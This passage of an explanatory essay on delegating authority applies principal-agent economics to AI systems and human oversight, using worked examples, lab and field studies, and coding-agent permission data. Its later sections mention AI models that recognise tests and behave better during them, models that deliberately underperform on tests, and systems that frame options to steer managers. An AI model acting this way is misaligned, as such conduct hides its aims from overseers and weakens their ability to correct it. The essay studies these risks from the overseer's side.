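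Suppose that congruence is 0.5 and that the principal's best project is worth either 0.2 or 1.8 to her, with equal probability. The average is still 1, so she gets 0.391 whether she keeps authority or delegates fully. If she can replace the agent's project at a cost of 0.3, she will do so only when hers is worth 1.8. The agent's effort is then 0.62, compared with 0.50 if she keeps authority and 0.75 if she delegates fully, and her payoff rises to 0.402. If replacing the project costs 1, her payoff falls to 0.385, which is less than she gets from either simpler arrangement. The right to intervene late still discourages the agent, so it helps the principal only if the cost of using it is low enough when a lot is at stake.

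### Can a boss give authority away?

Like the cap on the budget, full delegation in this model works only if the boss can commit to it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so she keeps formal authority and can delegate only informally, through the kind of promise that Alonso and Matouschek studied.

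The promise is hard to keep in the example. At a congruence of 0.8, delegation is worth 0.045 more to the principal per period than keeping authority. But when both parties know the payoffs and want different projects, she can gain 1 immediately by overruling him. If she would then lose all later trust, she keeps her word only if she values the next period at least about 96 per cent as much as the present one.

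The objection is therefore strong for delegation inside a firm. It is weaker where a court would uphold the agent's right to decide, as when a contract or a company's charter gives him that right. It doesn't apply to real authority that comes from the principal's ignorance, because a boss who hasn't had time to look into a proposal doesn't know what she would gain by refusing it. At a congruence of 0.8, the overloaded principal got 0.594 without making any promise, slightly more than the 0.586 from delegation at the original cost of searching.

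### Tests in the laboratory

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned the model into a game and had students in Zurich play it. A principal and an agent faced 36 cards. One lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was best for the principal and another was best for the agent, each worth 40 points to the player who preferred it. The other 33 paid nothing. The principal could first irrevocably give the agent the right to choose a card. Each player then chose a probability of seeing all the cards, at a cost that rose with the square of that probability. There were ten rounds, and pairs changed after each one.

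The researchers varied how many points each player got from the other's favourite card. Counting only the points above the 10 that were always available, a payoff of 20 corresponds to a congruence of one third, and a payoff of 35 to five sixths.

| Principal's points from the agent's favourite | Agent's points from the principal's favourite | Predicted delegation | Observed delegation | Principal's earnings, keeping authority | Principal's earnings, delegating |
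|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 14% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 36% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 43% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

The model predicted the choice of card well. Principals who had authority and could see the cards always took their own favourite, and those who could not see them followed the agent's recommendation 94 per cent of the time. Principals also delegated more often when congruence was high, but far less often than they should have. The table compares the earnings of different people, so part of the gap could reflect differences between those who chose to delegate and those who did not. But the researchers also asked principals how hard they expected the agent to work. In the last of the four versions, these expectations implied that principals would have earned more by delegating in 92 per cent of the cases in which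 they kept authority.

In a separate version with 50 rounds and a larger gain from delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5 per cent of the time in the second half, so inexperience explains only part of their reluctance. Disliking being overruled seems to explain more of it. Principals who had delegated, seen the cards and watched the agent choose his own favourite were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had got the same payoff without seeing the cards.

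Compared with the predictions, players with authority also searched too hard, and those without it searched too little. Depending on the version, between 30 and 50 per cent of subordinates made no effort, although a small effort cost almost nothing. Losing authority therefore discouraged people more than the model predicts, which makes the case for delegation stronger than the theoretical payoffs suggest.

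Later experiments suggest that people value the right to decide for its own sake. Dessein and Holden (2021), in *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, cite an estimate that this value averages 17 per cent of the money at stake. In their model, managers who enjoy deciding may do so even when they know nothing, instead of rubber-stamping a subordinate's recommendation. The problem tends to be worst at the top. A university president who knows nothing about a job candidate may refuse to leave the choice to a dean, because the dean may in turn leave it to a department head whose interests are even further from the president's. In Zurich, though, principals who kept the right to decide but knew nothing rarely ignored the agent's recommendation.

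### A test with procurement officers in Pakistan

In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) worked with the government of Punjab to test a transfer of authority. The study involved 600 officers who buy supplies such as paper and cleaning products for public offices. The Accountant General's office has to approve the paperwork before a supplier gets paid, and it can delay payment by asking for more documents.

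The researchers randomly assigned the officers to four groups. One group got more autonomy. Its officers could spend 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) without prior approval, and the accountants could demand only the documents on a fixed list. Officers in the second group could earn bonuses of half a month's to two months' salary for getting good value. The third group got both the autonomy and the bonus scheme, and the fourth got neither. The researchers then compared the prices of more than 20,000 purchases, adjusting for the exact type of good.

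Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9 per cent, with no fall in quality. Bonuses alone reduced them by 3 per cent, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They also found no sign that autonomy had led to more purchases at extremely high prices, which one would expect if officers had used it to steal.

The results depended on how quickly a district's accountants approved purchases, which the researchers measured by the share left until the last month of the financial year. Where that share was below 22 per cent, autonomy made no difference to prices, but under the slowest accountants it cut them by up to 20 per cent. Bonuses, by contrast, cut prices by 6 per cent under quick accountants and had no effect once the share passed 48 per cent. The researchers had not planned this comparison before the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the average effects.

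Officers with more autonomy spent 16 per cent more time on procurement, as Aghion and Tirole would predict. But the accountants were looking for known kinds of wrongdoing, so the setting is closer to a monitoring model, in which more checking should help. It didn't help here because the accountants had interests of their own, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model the principal does the checking herself.

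Bandiera and colleagues illustrate the difference with assumed prices. An honest officer pays 100 if he works alone or under an honest accountant, but 135 under a dishonest one. A dishonest officer pays 123 alone, 113 under an honest accountant and 138 under a dishonest one. If half the officers are dishonest, the average price without any accountant is 111.5. Requiring an accountant's approval lowers this average only if fewer than one accountant in six is dishonest.

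The officers' cash purchases still faced an audit after the year ended. Bandiera and colleagues recommend relying more on such audits, because an officer has less reason to bribe someone who can't block the purchase. They also suggest paying the auditors a share of the savings.

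## Applying the theory to AI agents and human oversight

In most of the models so far, the principal doesn't know the state but does know the agent's bias. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call the assumption of a known bias unrealistic for AI systems. Developers train a system towards certain aims and then test how it behaves, but they still don't know exactly what it will pursue once it is in use.

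### When the bias is unknown

Suppose head office lets an AI system set the division's budget. The system can identify the right figure, but its bias is 0.05 with 95 per cent probability and 0.8 with 5 per cent probability. The expected loss from full delegation is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.8², or about 0.034, and the unlikely large bias accounts for 0.032 of it.

If head office knew that the bias was 0.05, it would set the cap at 0.95. Here it has to allow for both cases. For a system with bias b, raising the cap c slightly increases the loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)². At the best cap these effects cancel out on average, which gives

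c = 1 − √(average of b²)

as long as every possible bias is below the cap. The best cap is therefore about 0.81, and it cuts the loss to 0.013. The average bias is only 0.09, which would suggest a cap of 0.91, but that is too loose because the loss grows with the square of the bias. The tighter cap has a price. If the system turns out to be well aligned, the loss is 0.0041 instead of the 0.0023 under a cap of 0.95.

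| Probability that the bias is 0.8 | Loss, full delegation | Best cap | Loss, best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.91 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.034 | 0.81 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 0.066 | 0.76 | 0.021 |
| 20% | 0.130 | 0.69 | 0.033 |

Deciding alone still results in a loss of 0.083. At a probability of 20 per cent, full delegation results in a larger loss, but delegation under a cap results in less than half as much.

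Head office could also offer two sets of limits and see which one the agent picks. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) shows that when losses are squared and the state is uniform, one cap for every type of agent is best, whatever the possible biases and their probabilities. Different types may choose differently between two intervals, but head office gains from this only if one of the sets has a gap, and with squared losses the harm from the gap outweighs that gain.

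Letting the agent choose between two sets of permitted budgets can help if the loss is proportional to the error. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, so that the best single cap is 0.75. Head office does slightly better by offering two sets. The first allows any budget up to 0.75 except those between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second allows any budget from 0.4 to 0.74. An agent with the smaller bias picks the first set because it sometimes wants a budget below 0.4. An agent with the larger bias never wants one that low, so it picks the second set, accepting the lower cap to avoid the gap.

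Finding out the bias before delegating would be far more useful. In the main example, head office would then set a cap of 0.95 for the well-aligned system and decide alone if the bias was 0.8. That would cut the loss from 0.013 to 0.006. But a badly biased system must be unable to pass the test for bias, and a system that recognises a test may behave better during it. In its *Risk Report* (2026) on its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic says it is "very unlikely" that it has failed to detect severe and pervasive misalignment. It lists, as one of the report's limitations, the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

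Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions. If the developer and an outside evaluator can't settle the question, a customer has little basis for choosing between the rows of the table.

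A single number may also describe an AI system's bias poorly. In *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), five AI models chose working hours for imaginary workers, sometimes with instructions that conflicted with the worker's interests. With those instructions, Claude mostly kept to the best choice for the worker, GLM mostly moved to lower incomes and GPT-mini mostly moved to higher ones. Qwen moved in both directions, depending on the case.

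In the budget example, head office doesn't need to know the direction of a constant bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.2 upwards or downwards, head office can permit budgets from 0.2 to 0.8. Each limit restrains only a system biased towards it, so the loss is the same as if head office knew the direction. A bias that changes with the state, like Qwen's, is harder to contain, because the errors may fall in the middle of the range, where limits at the ends have no effect.

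### Trusting an agent with everything or with one kind of decision

Herrmann and colleagues ask what a principal must believe about an agent before she should let it make every decision. If they share values, she must trust its judgement completely, meaning that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain size, she comes to expect the same.

The condition is stricter if the agent's values may differ from the principal's. Whenever the principal would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent must prefer it too. Otherwise, there would be some decision between two actions that she should have kept for herself. Few principals could say that any adviser, human or AI, meets this condition.

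A principal who delegates only one kind of decision needs much less. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent and will be offered a bet on rain at odds she doesn't yet know. The agent is underconfident. It puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent when it is going to rain and at 40 per cent when it isn't. She should let it decide, whatever the odds are, because it never does worse than she would and sometimes does better. But if she heard the agent's estimate of 60 per cent, she would know that rain was certain and would accept some bets that the agent turns down.

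In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it gets her 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two values that are not in the box, but he values whatever is inside at either 4 more or 3 less than she does. Herrmann and colleagues score delegation at −0.92 and Alice's own choice at −2, where lower is better, so delegation looks much worse.

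The payoffs are much closer than the scores. Across the twelve cases in the paper's list, Alice gets 23/12 on average, or about 1.92, if Bob decides and 2 if she does. The scores exaggerate the difference mainly because a good box left shut counts as a loss as well as a missed gain. If Bob shared her values exactly, she would get 2.33 by letting him decide. His information raises her payoff by 0.33 and his misalignment lowers it by 0.42, so she would do better to delegate if Bob were slightly better aligned.

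The paper's framework also includes the agent's reach, meaning the options available to it. In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can reach only three boxes, while Bob can reach those and two more, both good. A decision is worth 0.67 on average if she makes it and 1.9 if he does, so she should delegate even if he keeps 1 each time. Greater reach can also do harm, because an AI system may have access to options that are much worse for the principal than any of her own.

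### The person who checks

Most organisations that use AI systems keep a person in charge of them, at least formally. In Aghion and Tirole's model, that person (the principal) has less reason to check the more likely the agent is to find its best project and the higher the congruence. With the costs used earlier and a congruence of 0.8, the principal found the best project herself 26 per cent of the time. If congruence and the agent's probability of success were both 0.95, she would do so only 5 per cent of the time.

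This is reasonable as long as her belief about the congruence is correct. But she uses that belief to decide how much to check, and the less she checks, the fewer chances she has to discover that it is wrong.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) was an early application of the model to AI. In it, a principal has a human employee and an AI system, such as a lorry driver and self-driving software. The AI system is fully aligned with the principal but does not always find an answer. The employee is only partly aligned and has to be motivated to look for one.

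Suppose the employee's congruence is 0.9 and that, without AI, he always finds his favourite project. The principal then gets 0.9. Now she adds an AI system that finds her own favourite 80 per cent of the time and gives it the final say. The employee's work matters only in the other 20 per cent of cases, so his effort falls from 1 to 0.2. She gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.836, less than the 0.9 she got without AI. If his effort had stayed at 1, she would have got 0.98.

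Giving the employee the final say doesn't solve the problem. If the employer's favourite project gives him 90 per cent of his best payoff, he also puts in less effort, because he can fall back on the AI system's suggestion. Her payoff is then 0.828, and the system has to succeed about 89 per cent of the time before she gains from having it. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may sometimes prefer a less reliable system, or even one whose suggestions the employee dislikes, to keep him working.

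The example depends on the employee being almost perfect when he works alone. If he had half as much at stake, he would succeed only half the time without AI and bring the principal 0.45. Adding the same AI system would raise the principal's payoff to 0.818, even though the employee would almost stop trying.

Some later evidence supports the worry. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

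*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found a much weaker effect when people online judged whether statements were true with help from the AI model GPT-4o. People tried less when the AI was confident, but the better information more than made up for it, so there was no reason to hide the AI's assessment or make it vaguer. The larger problem was that people gave too much weight to their own opinions. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had simply followed it.

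The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to give people the uncertain cases. Showing people the AI's assessment of those cases added almost nothing. In a 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy would still send some cases to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. Fact-checking favours this result because everyone wants a correct answer, so bias in the sense of delegation theory hardly arises.

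### Who decides in practice

Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, provide some of the best data on real authority. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

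An approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove that users approve without looking, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with the automated check. Even so, such a large drop within a session is hard to explain unless people stop reading the requests.

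Users behave differently when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, and they reject 39 per cent of plans. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict this, because a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a single command and is therefore more worth checking. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in another Anthropic study, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, which resembles contingent delegation.

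Overload makes it harder to check everything. Anthropic says permission requests can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. It also reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point switched the requests off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

People may also delegate too much because they overestimate how much AI systems are like them. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans to make nine decisions about matters such as risk and generosity, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Given 100 tokens to share with a stranger, people gave away 27 on average and expected the model to give away 32, but it gave away 49. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does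 better by not cooperating, 57 per cent of people cooperated. They expected the model to cooperate 51 per cent of the time, but it did so only 10 per cent of the time.

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to the model's. Participants also tended to expect the model to share their own tastes, and experience with AI made little difference. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may be closer to what people expect, but the researchers think people will keep projecting their own tastes onto models.

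They also show that better alignment can hurt a user who makes this mistake. Suppose head office always believes that the bias is half its true size and considers only full delegation or deciding alone. If the true bias is 0.6, head office estimates it at 0.3, expects a loss of 0.09 from delegating and decides alone, with a loss of 0.083. If the developer reduces the bias to 0.5, head office estimates it at 0.25, expects a loss of 0.063 and delegates. Its actual loss is 0.25, three times as much as before.

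### When to defer to a capable system

The case for deferring rests on accuracy. If a system's bias is known to be 0.05, full delegation gives head office a loss of 0.0025. If head office instead replaces one decision in ten with its own guess of 0.5, the loss rises to about 0.011, more than four times as much. A person who overrules a well-aligned system without having better information adds errors. There is also little reason to expect a person and an AI system to do better together than either would alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cites a review of earlier experiments, most of which found no such benefit.

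But the argument depends on the bias being small. Dessein found that a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation unless the conflict is extreme, and she may be unable to rule out extreme conflict with an AI system. Suppose the bias is again 0.05 or, with a probability of 5 per cent, 0.8, and head office promises to refuse any budget above 1.05. The system with the smaller bias never asks for more than that, so the promise does not affect its decisions. Even if the system with the larger bias asks for exactly 1.05 whenever it would have asked for more, the expected loss falls from 0.034 to 0.019. Head office can therefore limit the loss from a badly biased system by vetoing only extreme requests, and it does not need to know the right budget to do so.

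The argument from initiative is also weaker. Aghion and Tirole's principal gives up authority so that the agent will work harder, but Athey and colleagues note that AI systems have no significant cost of effort. Suppose congruence is 0.8 and the agent finds its favourite project 71 per cent of the time whoever has authority. The principal then gets 0.615 if she keeps the decision and 0.589 if she delegates it. When the agent's effort is fixed, keeping authority is never worse for her in this model, because she can still approve the agent's proposal whenever she has nothing better. A system that deliberately underperforms would be an exception, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which models did this on tests, but it is far from clear that more authority would make such a system try harder.

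Only the human's effort still depends on who has authority. A person who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands soon stops reading them, and asking for more approvals makes this worse. It makes more sense to let the system take routine steps within fixed limits and save the person's attention for plans and unusual requests.

Even careful attention may not be enough if the system decides what the person sees. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the right to sign off. If the right budget is 0.4 and a system with a bias of 0.2 offers a choice between 0.6 and 0.9, a manager who picks the lower option still chooses exactly the budget that the system's bias favours. Park adds that the vendor's training restricts which recommendations a system will make, and that the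 customer can neither see nor change those restrictions. In Park's experiments, training a model to follow the vendor's values made it much less likely to change its recommendation when the circumstances justified a change. A manager can protect herself by asking for options from another source, but only if she has the time and knows enough to suspect that something is missing.

Irreversible harm is the strongest reason to keep a decision rather than delegate it. Contingent delegation works because the principal can stop a project later at some loss, but she can't recall a payment or restore a database that has no backup. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tighter limits on actions like these than on drafting an email, because someone can still correct a draft. They also distinguish tasks by how easy the result is to verify. A mathematical proof is safe to delegate even to a system with unknown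 aims, because a computer can check every step. Checking open-ended research is much harder, so the principal has to rely on the system's aims or pay for expensive review.

The more capable an AI system is, the more harm people can do by overruling it without good information. But greater capability can also make it riskier to let the system decide. METR's reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because those models could not do certain things. As systems improve, there will be less reason to think the risk is low unless developers also learn more about the systems' aims.
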